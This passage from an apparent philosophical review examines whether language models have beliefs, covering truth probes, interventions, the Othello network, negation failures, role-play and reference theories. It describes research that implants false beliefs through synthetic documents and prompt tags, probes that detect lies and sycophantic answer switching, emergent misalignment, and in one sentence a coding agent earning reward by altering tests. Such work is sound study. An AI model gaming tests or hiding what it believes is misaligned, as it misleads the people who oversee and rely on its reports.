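Suppose there were only two activations, and training gave them weights of 2 and −1. A sentence with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, which a standard S-shaped function converts to a probability of 0.92 that the sentence is true. A sentence with activations of −0.5 and 1 would score −2, which converts to 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Sentences further along it get higher scores. Real models have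 far more activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small one, has 4,096 for each token at each of its 32 layers.

A probe has so many numbers to draw on that it can succeed by computing something the model itself doesn't compute. Researchers therefore also need interventions, and a network that plays a board game provides an example of how probes and interventions can be used together.

### The Othello network

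The main example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, is a small transformer trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares and turning over each other's discs. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it a board or the rules, and it learned to propose legal moves. Probes identified each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Li and colleagues left out of its training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games, so it hadn't simply memorised its training games.

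The activations might still have stored only the list of moves, with the probes working out the board from rules they learned in their own training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses a simplified example to explain how an intervention tests for this. Suppose one activation is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. Researchers give the network a game in which the square is black, change the 1 to −1, and let the network continue. If it now outputs moves that would be legal with a white disc there, it was using that activation to keep track of the square. Edits of this kind changed the Othello network's moves as expected.

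Li and colleagues had to use small neural networks as probes, because linear probes were poor at telling black from white. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if they coded each square as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. This coding suits a network that predicts both players' moves, since the rule for a legal move is then the same for both. The network studied by Li and colleagues therefore did represent the board in a simple form, using categories they hadn't tried.

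The Othello network scores well on accuracy and use. It can't score on uniformity because it deals with only one subject, and the same is true of the belief geometry in small transformers. The network's record of the board is real and useful, but it serves only one purpose, like the ant's record of its distance from home. The network's moves also seem to depend partly on a collection of narrow rules of thumb.

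### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on a language model's activations for sentences such as "Penguins can fly". The probes met the condition of accuracy by separating true sentences from false ones, but none of the sentences contained a negation. The probes failed the condition of coherence when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

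Collin Burns and colleagues had instead used coherence, searching without labels for a direction on which the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein report that this method was fragile too, which they attribute to the many properties besides truth that are also coherent. For example, if most Westerners believe a sentence, they generally disbelieve its negation.

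In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the problem with negation to two separate directions, which together make up a two-dimensional truth subspace. True sentences score high on the general direction whether or not they contain "not". On the polarity direction, true sentences score high if they are affirmative and low if they are negated. Suppose we write truth as +1 or −1, and polarity as +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. A probe that mixes the two directions then gives a sentence the score

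*a* × truth + *b* × truth × polarity

If the training sentences are all affirmative, polarity is always +1, so the data do not constrain *b* to be small. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, "Paris is in France" scores 4, which is correctly positive. But "Paris is not in Australia", which is also true, scores −2, while the false "Paris is not in France" scores 2.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities at every layer. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes labelled almost all true negated sentences false and almost all false ones true. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in the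 middle layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. The early layers may register only that Paris is associated with France, and the model may take the "not" into account later. The model does reach a coherent representation, but a researcher who chose an early layer would get the wrong answer for nearly every negated sentence.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) tested whether a model uses a truth direction in its activations. They asked it whether a sentence was true, altered its activations along that direction, and checked whether it became more likely to give the opposite answer. Their results show that the direction matters when the model judges sentences, but a belief should also affect the believer's other behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its state for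 "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should choose the newspaper. Such tests are hard to design because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals. For example, an honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

### One truth direction or many?

Herrmann and Levinstein had weak evidence against uniformity, and there is now much more. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

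Poulis and colleagues tested probes on progressively harder sentences. Probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on combinations of two facts, but did much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on sentences of that type scored 0.82 on them, while one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact about a city also turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original one. However, all four models had fewer than ten billion weights and the probes used a single token, so the models may have represented the harder truths in a way that these probes missed.

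In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on flattery. They asked the model science questions, asked again after a user claimed a relevant PhD and gave an answer, and selected the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 at detecting these switches.

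Ying and colleagues count the switches as lies because they take the model's first answer to show what it believed. But the model may have changed its mind, as a student might after hearing from a mathematician, and then there would be no lie to detect. A probe trained on the switches themselves detected them almost perfectly, which counts against this reading because it means the model still had some internal trace of the difference. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together also did well on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single subject.

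Ying and colleagues then tested for use by pushing the activations of a smaller Llama model along different directions while it considered 1,024 factual questions. Pushing along specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. Pushing along the most general direction lowered them by about 7%, and the specialised direction for flattery lowered them even more. These effects are small, and factual questions suit directions that came from factual sentences. Still, the general direction did badly on use even though it did best on uniformity. One explanation they offer is that the probe builds the general direction out of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect what the model writes.

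### Implanting false beliefs

Researchers who test a model on ordinary facts have to assume that it believes the truth. They can avoid this assumption by giving the model a false belief and checking whether their methods detect it, much as Adams gave his rats an aversion instead of guessing what they liked.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared asserting the claim in the prompt, editing the weights that seemed to store the original fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, in which the claim was true. The last method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

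To see how far a belief spread, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim. For the claim about cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had been prompted or trained on documents passed, except on the most absurd claims, while models with edited weights did badly. The researchers then challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue with it over four turns. Prompted models often gave in. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim, and some tried to persuade the other model. Letting a trained model reason for longer made almost no difference.

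Inside the model, ordinary truth probes classified most of the claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, both after document training and after prompting. If that is enough for belief, the prompted models also believed the claims, even though they dropped them when challenged. Perhaps they believed them briefly, as a trusting listener might. Or the probes may have been detecting what the conversation so far supported, whether or not the model accepted it.

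Slocum and colleagues then set a harder test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained new probes to tell false from true across many subjects. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from before. Catching an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up on words of surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages.

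Document training does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of use and coherence when the claim is plausible, but less well when it is absurd. The model that had learned the cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. People can be inconsistent in this way too, and Schwitzgebel would probably call it an in-between case of belief.

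Document training requires a separate round of training for every new belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed in the tag before each document, and tested it on facts not included in its training. A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag as its source. In one test, the tag contained the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a user asked for an itinerary for Canada's capital that took account of the altitude. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The beliefs were weaker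 under challenge than those from ordinary document training.

In a further round of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. They acknowledge that this could teach it to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes. So they also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they push the model towards saying, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in English and Chinese. Many of these words appeared in the lens's output when the original model had a false fact in its prompt. With the trained model, about as few appeared as for true facts.

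This is evidence that the model wasn't privately rejecting what it said. It is weaker evidence that the model believed what it said, because an actor absorbed in a part may not be thinking "false" either. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model, so training might have moved the signs of disbelief to where the lens would miss them. That is less likely because the lens still showed signs of disbelief when models that had learned one false fact were given a different one.

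Newer tools don't require researchers to choose the words in advance. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They have detected misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. But an oracle's answer is itself fluent text from a language model, so researchers have to check it against other evidence, just as they would a model's assent to a claim.

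### Playing a part

A model playing Aristotle will say that the sun goes round the earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether anything changes inside the model when it does this. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Darwin, and scored sentences that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 is the average score for false sentences and 1 is the average for true ones.

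| Training | Rise in the score of false claims | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The longer character training started from a written description of the character's outlook and included the model's reflections on itself in character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. That row used different false claims, and the rise of 0.28 is for claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

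Training on the character's answers taught the model to play Darwin convincingly but didn't make it believe in the aether. Prompting also changed what the model said much more than how it represented truth. Slocum and colleagues found that prompting could reverse a truth probe's classification of a claim, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used the most persuasive prompts they could find, and those prompts argued that the claim was true. A character prompt only tells the model who to be. People would also respond differently to an argument than to an instruction to play a character.

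The row for longer character training is harder to interpret. That model defended the claims at least as often as the misaligned model did, but the claims' probe score rose less than half as much. The two models therefore look similar when judged by behaviour but not when judged by the probe.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes can detect falsehoods that a model writes in character. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, half from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant says when it has no reason to lie. Many of the eight existing probes they tested did badly, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. In many of the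 datasets used to train such probes, the prompt alone reveals which answers are dishonest, so a probe can do well without detecting dishonesty.

What a model represents as true can also change without any instruction to role-play. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. This mostly affected the topics under discussion, not general knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left stability over time out of their conditions. Changes in how a model represents the topics under discussion may just be learning from the conversation, so it seems reasonable to require stability only where the conversation has given no reason for a change.

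### Truth, or what experts say?

A probe that passes every test so far might still be detecting something that merely goes along with truth. To train a probe, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, but such sentences are also easy to look up and accepted by scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that adding more of them can't show which property the probe detects, because the sentences have all three. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) accepts that truth probes probably capture the overlap between widely held human beliefs and objective facts.

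von Klinski and colleagues built datasets that separate truth from three possible stand-ins. In one, earlier examples in the prompt made a false answer more *likely* than the true one. Another dealt with what the current character privately believes, for example that 7 × 6 = 13. The last set truth against obedience. The model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that the wrong "[11]" followed the instruction and the correct "(13)" did not. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts along with answers that broke instructions, passed all three. These stand-ins can evidently be removed with better training data.

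The influence of expert opinion is harder to remove, even with implanted facts. No real expert thinks that cakes bake at 450°F, but the invented documents are full of textbooks and bakers who say so, and the model has no apparent way to distinguish them from real experts. Widespread assertion may also have some effect. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the model placed the false beliefs of past eras at about 0.38 on the scale from false to true before it was trained on the character's answers, and at 0.43 afterwards. The starting value may be that high because so many books assert these beliefs.

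Arithmetic provides some evidence that probes detect truth rather than opinion. Whether 37 + 15 = 52 doesn't depend on what anyone says, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on such sums also separated true from false statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 or higher at one of the later layers. There is no obvious reason why a probe that detected expert opinion would do this. But probes worked much less well on calculations with two or three steps. The evidence that they detect truth is therefore weakest for claims that a model has to work out, which are the ones where truth and common opinion are most likely to differ.

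The distinction hardly matters for many subjects. Most people believe whatever physicists tell them about quarks, and a model that has only read about quarks is in the same position. It matters when a system knows more than the experts. If a model has found an error in an accepted theory, a probe that tracks expert opinion will wrongly indicate that the model believes the theory.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the related problem that the labels record what the researchers know, so if the model is mistaken about some of the sentences, a probe trained on those labels is trained to disagree with it. Many probes only measure how far a sentence lies from a dividing line, so their scores aren't credences, and a score twice as high doesn't mean that the model is twice as confident. A probe with only two categories may also confidently classify a sentence as true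 or false when it is neither.

### From representation to action

Goldstein and Levinstein judged language models by five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. The model's states should carry information about the world, cause what the model does, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds good evidence for all five. For example, researchers have used linear probes to read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2. Others traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes verse, and found that it activates possible rhyming words before it starts the line that will end with one of them. But some models that learn "A is B" can't then answer questions about "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein take such failures to show that the representations are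 complicated and sensitive to context, but still conclude that models have them.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which break a job into parts, write and test the code, and change the plan when something fails. Such an agent can naturally be described as believing that the bug is in a certain file and wanting to fix it. That description might not be accurate, because a user set the goal, rewording a request can change what a model does, and training may have given the model a patchwork of habits instead of a coherent set of aims. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the question as open and think that instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires.

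They suggest two replies. One is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. This fits the finding that a model's representations of a conversation's topic shift while its general knowledge stays the same, since the different agents would agree about most things. The other is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it is lying to some of them. To support this second reply, researchers would have to show that the model's beliefs stay the same while its answers change. That would require a better lie detector than most of those von Klinski and colleagues tested.

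Smolin and Wilder's results supply some of the missing evidence about dispositions, at least for the most capable models. A single degree of belief could largely explain those models' stated probabilities and decisions. Smolin and Wilder inferred it from the models' answers alone. The case for belief would be much stronger if a probe recovered the same degree of belief from the activations, and if changing those activations changed the decisions to match.

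## What are the environment and niche of a language model?

A frog's environment and the niche that shaped it are both found in its pond, but a language model's could be any of three things: the text that developers trained it on, the world that text describes, or the conversations and tasks in which people use it. The choice can change whether a model's internal state counts as correct. Suppose thousands of old web pages list a town's last bus at 11:00, but the council has since moved it to 10:50. A model trained on those pages has an internal state that makes it answer "11:00". That state is correct if it is about what people write, but wrong if it is about the bus. If a user has just pasted in the new timetable, the model also has better evidence in the conversation than in its training data.

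### Does a text predictor aim at the truth?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has had only pre-training, and so has learned only to predict text, has no beliefs. They grant that some of its states may represent the world, but deny that this is enough to make them beliefs. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, while other representations can have other standards. For example, if a man who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant imagines that he is, nothing is wrong with his imagining, but if he *believes* it, his belief is defective, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

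Success in pre-training means predicting text well, so Hofweber and colleagues infer that a model's internal states work as they should whenever they help with prediction. An accurate picture of the world will often help, but by this standard there would be nothing wrong with a simpler, false picture that predicted the text better. The standard doesn't require consistency either. People learn from a world without contradictions, but a model learns from text full of them, so a model that captured the text faithfully would contradict itself too.

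This argument moves too quickly from the purpose of training to the purpose of every state that training produces. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and would favour a false signal over a true one if it helped frogs reproduce. Yet the signal that makes a frog snap can still have the more specific function of indicating food. If the argument worked for language models, it would also seem to show that no animal has beliefs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against a related mistake they call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a model does nothing but predict tokens because pre-training rewards token prediction. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but the legal moves depend on the board, so training favoured states that kept track of the board.

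The argument is stronger where the text doesn't match the world. The Othello network's training games always followed the rules, so tracking the board never made its predictions worse. In the bus example, a state that tracked the real departure time would lead to worse predictions than one that tracked the time given on the old pages. Pre-training therefore favours the second state, as it does wherever a mistake is common in print.

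### Training for truth

Few people use a model that has had only pre-training. Hofweber and colleagues think a model can acquire truth as a standard in three ways. Developers can reward truthful answers, using ratings from people. They can connect the model to a camera or another source of perception. Or they can choose the training text because it is true. If the text only happened to be true, truth would not be part of the model's purpose.

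They also raise the worry that, in the first method, raters can reward only what they think is true. A rater who wrongly believes that the last bus leaves at 11:00 will mark down the correct answer, 10:50. The child in Dretske's account of learning depends in the same way on what adults take to be birds, but this does no harm because adults are nearly always right about birds. Raters are about as reliable on the capital of France. They are much less reliable on whether a long proof is valid, so a model trained on their ratings of proofs learns to write what looks valid to them. Truth may therefore be the standard for a model's states on some subjects but not on others. Automatic checks avoid the rater's opinion, though they depend on how well somebody designed them.

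A camera alone may not do much to make a model's states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A neural network trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict what comes next in them. Its data include sights, sounds and movements, but like a model trained on text, it only continues records of other people's dealings with the world. They conclude that whether a system's states are about the world depends on what training selected those states for, and that having images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

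### Functions that come from training

Their own account, a form of teleosemantics, requires a state to carry information about something in the world and to have acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning.

Text-trained models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model is connected to uranium in the same way, with one more step in between.

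For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. Raters who reward factual accuracy give the model the ultimate function of producing true statements. A false statement is then a failure by the standard of the model's own function, and the state that produced it misrepresents the world. Frequent failures don't remove this function, just as they didn't for the vervet monkeys' eagle calls.

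Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a prompt can briefly give a model a function. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their red, green and blue values, then asked it for the values of other colours. Its answers were right or wrong about colours, not just about text. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the model acquired a function from the examples and lost it when the task ended.

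Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that history can't make this much difference. Suppose developers train a model on human feedback, but it already answers so well that none of its weights change. The files from before and after are identical, yet only the second has been through the training that is supposed to connect its states to the world. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people uploaded and copied both files, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, although no inspection could tell them apart.

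He overstates the contrast, because Coelho Mollo and Millière allow the earlier file some content too, at least about games. Anyone who accepts that identical frogs in two ponds can have states with different contents should be able to accept the same about identical files. But the objection does show that the history adds little for someone who has the file and wants to predict what the model will do next. Søgaard also points out that "function" is ambiguous here. An artefact's function is what its makers designed it for, while an organism's functions come from selection. A language model has a training objective, but developers also decide which models to keep based on what the models can do. In the bus example, the function of predicting the old pages favours 11:00, and the function of being useful to passengers favours 10:50.

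### Reference inherited from people

Another way to connect a model's words to the world is simpler and doesn't depend on any particular kind of training. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it.

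Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. Nothing Luke knows would distinguish Peano from Gödel. When he uses the name, it still refers to Peano, because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. If a model learns from the sentence Luke read and repeats the mistake, the name "Peano" has the same history in its output as in his speech. So it is misleading to say that a model receives only strings of symbols. The strings have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories.

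Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle the matter, which depends on whether a model counts as a member of the linguistic community. One reason for doubt is that Kripke, who developed this view of names, required a speaker to *intend* to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Millière and Buckner report two replies. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training text. Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that even mechanical repetition can pass a name on.

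If a name can be passed on that easily, we learn very little about a system from the fact that its words refer. Søgaard notes that a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that the history of a word doesn't explain what internal organisation allows its inherited reference to guide a model's behaviour. Neither point refutes Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask only whether a model's *words* refer and leave open whether the model itself does. But both points matter for belief, because whether a model has a belief depends on what its states do. If it has a belief that it expresses with the word "Peano", the history of the word is a good reason to think that the belief is about Peano.

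### Identical weights in different surroundings

Developers on Twin Earth, where the rivers contain XYZ instead of H₂O, could train a model with exactly the same weights as one of ours. On an externalist view, the two models' states would be about different liquids, and a researcher who examined only the weights would have no way of knowing which. Chalmers describes three ways for an interpreter of AI systems to deal with this:

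- Include facts about the environment among the data. The difficulty is that nobody can easily say in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown.
- Attribute only narrow content, which depends on what is inside the system. Chalmers thinks this may be enough for many purposes.
- Mix the two, using facts about the environment where they are available and falling back on descriptions elsewhere. Instead of "water", the interpreter might say "the clear liquid around here".

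The mixed approach seems the most practical, but "around here" needs adapting for a language model. The computer running it may be in a desert, while the water it has learned about is wherever the people who wrote its training text lived. "The liquid that those people call water" would be closer. A user who asks "When does the last bus go?" raises the same problem, because the question is about the bus in the user's town. The weights and training text don't determine which town that is. If anything available to the model does, it is the conversation.

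Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks such a model can at least represent the structure of the world, and that it arguably inherits meanings from the language it uses.

### Conversation as a habitat

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, propose that a language model's environment is conversation, in a broad sense that includes working with tools. To the extent that anyone selects models, they argue, it is for coping well with conversation, which often means producing what users find valuable. This environment can vary in four ways:

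- Weights and system instructions. These stay fixed during a conversation but shape everything in it. (System instructions are standing directions that a developer gives the model.)
- Prompts. A user may be asking for information, trying to persuade the model or testing its safeguards, and even the order of the words can matter.
- Tools. Some models can only write, while others can search the web, run programs or send email.
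- Retained context. A model may have the whole of an earlier exchange to draw on, part of it or none.

Counting the weights as part of the environment is odd, like counting a frog's brain as part of its pond. The model has to respond to the other three, and researchers can vary them without changing the model.

Friedman and Duede think that researchers should begin with behaviour in these varied conditions and look inside the model afterwards. They take the idea from a 2017 article on neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. The article also discusses weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had been testing them with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals resembled messages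 from other fish, while prey produced a signal in one small area. Testing with localised signals revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

For language models, Friedman and Duede's main example is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues. Models gave their opinion on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then made a related choice, for example between disposable and reusable cutlery. They then debated the issue, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. When Geng and colleagues repeated the questions, the models' opinions had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted to match. Other studies found that answers containing invented facts read more like stories than other answers do, so a strongly narrative style is a reason to check an answer. Neither result required access to activations.

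Friedman and Duede want behavioural research to use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability or trait being tested. They accept that a result from one kind of conversation may not hold in another, and regard this caution as a strength of their approach.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede's most specific objection to probes relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 distinction between belief and acceptance. In his sense, to accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Ruth has a flight early in the morning. She believes that the last bus goes at 11:00, but she must not miss it, so she plans as if it went at 10:50. If she had no flight, she would plan around 11:00. The stakes affect what she accepts but not what she believes, which changes only with the evidence.

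An acceptance can influence what a model writes, occur across many subjects and cohere reasonably well with other states, so Friedman and Duede conclude that a state could meet the usual conditions for belief and still be an acceptance. An ordinary truth probe would be too coarse to tell the difference, and they think that even designing a suitable set of training sentences would be a research project. To find out, researchers would have to change the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does. This would also help if a model's beliefs were fragmented, with different ones guiding its behavior in different contexts.

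They are right about probes trained and tested in a single setting. But researchers could also vary the stakes while reading the activations. They could tell a model in one conversation that the user has a flight to catch, and in another that the user can sleep on the sofa, and ask each time when the user should leave. If the advice changes while the probe's score for "The last bus goes at 11:00" stays the same, the probe is tracking something more like belief. If the score changes with the stakes, the state looks more like an acceptance. A new timetable should change the score in both conversations. The advice alone would be harder to interpret, since telling someone to leave early could reflect either caution or a belief that the bus goes early.

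Researchers can also use internal methods to find out where a mistake came from. Millière and Buckner describe how this would work for grammar. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. It may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented the subject correctly and gone wrong later, when producing the verb. Researchers can use a probe to check whether the model represented the subject as plural. If it did, they can change that state to singular and see whether the verb comes out right. If it does, they have evidence that the mistake came from misrepresenting the subject.

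The study by Geng and colleagues leaves open a similar question, whether a long debate persuaded the models or only led them to take a side. Friedman and Duede point out that one can state its results without saying that the models believe anything. That is convenient for predicting what a model will do after a debate, but it doesn't show whether the model was persuaded. Behaviour can be a poor guide to this, as Sturgeon and colleagues found when two models defended false claims about equally often but differed a good deal on a truth probe.

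Friedman and Duede don't want researchers to give up on internal methods, but they deny that these methods provide all, or even most, of the explanation. How much each approach contributes probably depends on the question. Researchers learned which signals to use by watching the electric fish hunt, but they then used those signals to discover a mechanism inside the fish.

### What changes when a model acts?

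Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to carry out tasks with tools, and the reward can then depend on what the model's actions achieve. This strengthens the case for functions that concern the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, written after the final version of the paper appeared in 2026, discusses robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with data about the robot's posture and movements. Training preserves at least some of their internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that bring about particular outcomes in the world. Attaching a robot body to an already trained language model just to carry out its commands would not have this effect, because the body's successes and failures would not have shaped the model.

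Coding agents can have a niche of this kind without a body. Suppose training rewards an agent when a repaired program passes its tests. A state that leads the agent to a particular file helps only if the bug is in that file, much as avoiding a caterpillar helped Ramsey's chicken only if the caterpillar was poisonous. No rater has to judge where the bug is. But if the agent can also earn the reward by altering the tests, training will favour states that carry information about the tests and how to change them, whether or not those states help it find the bug.

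When a system acts over several steps, an interpreter also has more evidence about its goals. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin requires more for desires, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, but most of these systems have goals that their designers specified.

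Tools also make it less clear which system has the belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the underlying model, to a planning module, or to the whole running system of model, memory and tools. Suppose an agent looks up the new timetable, writes "last bus 10:50" in a notes file and consults the file whenever someone asks. The agent as a whole always gets the time right. But the model, tested without the file, still answers "11:00", and a researcher who probes only the model could easily conclude that the agent has a false belief about the bus.

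## What if a language model's concepts differ from human ones?

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that a system can produce an English sentence without meaning what the sentence means in English. Their example is "Lucie is high risk", printed by a bank's computer. The computer's engineers trained it on past loans and chose the English label themselves, but the internal state behind the label may group applicants in a way that no loan officer would recognise. Anyone who thinks the output does mean that Lucie is high risk needs a theory of what gives it that meaning.

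Language models raise the same problem, because pre-training favours any internal classification that leads to the right words. The Othello network, for example, coded discs as "mine" and "yours" when researchers were looking for black and white. A language model's concepts can differ less from ours than the bank computer's can, because the model has to use its words correctly in millions of different sentences. If its concept of a bus were very unlike ours, it would soon say something strange about fares or bus lanes. But a smaller difference might show only in situations that people rarely write about.

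A name such as "Peano" may inherit its reference from our use of it, but that doesn't help much, because the internal state that produces the name could still group mathematicians differently than we do.

### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever call content alien when we have no way of expressing it. Suppose people in one community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system the hospital records, weather reports, crime figures and traffic data. It picks out a single factor, present in some patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a known parasite, or a disease nobody has named yet. But it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

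Researchers have already found something like the unnamed disease. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reports that they found a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which formed a smooth curve inside a model trained on epigenomic data (data on chemical changes that affect how genes work). But we can still describe this discovery in English, as "a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers".

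The data-mining system at least sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as an English predicate would. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that draws maps and may redesign its own methods. It might start to combine distance with time and political ties, until nobody could read its maps or even recognise them as maps. Chalmers would count map-like states as "generalized propositional attitudes", since they can be accurate or inaccurate without being built like sentences. A theory of belief could therefore include these states, but we would still need a way to interpret them.

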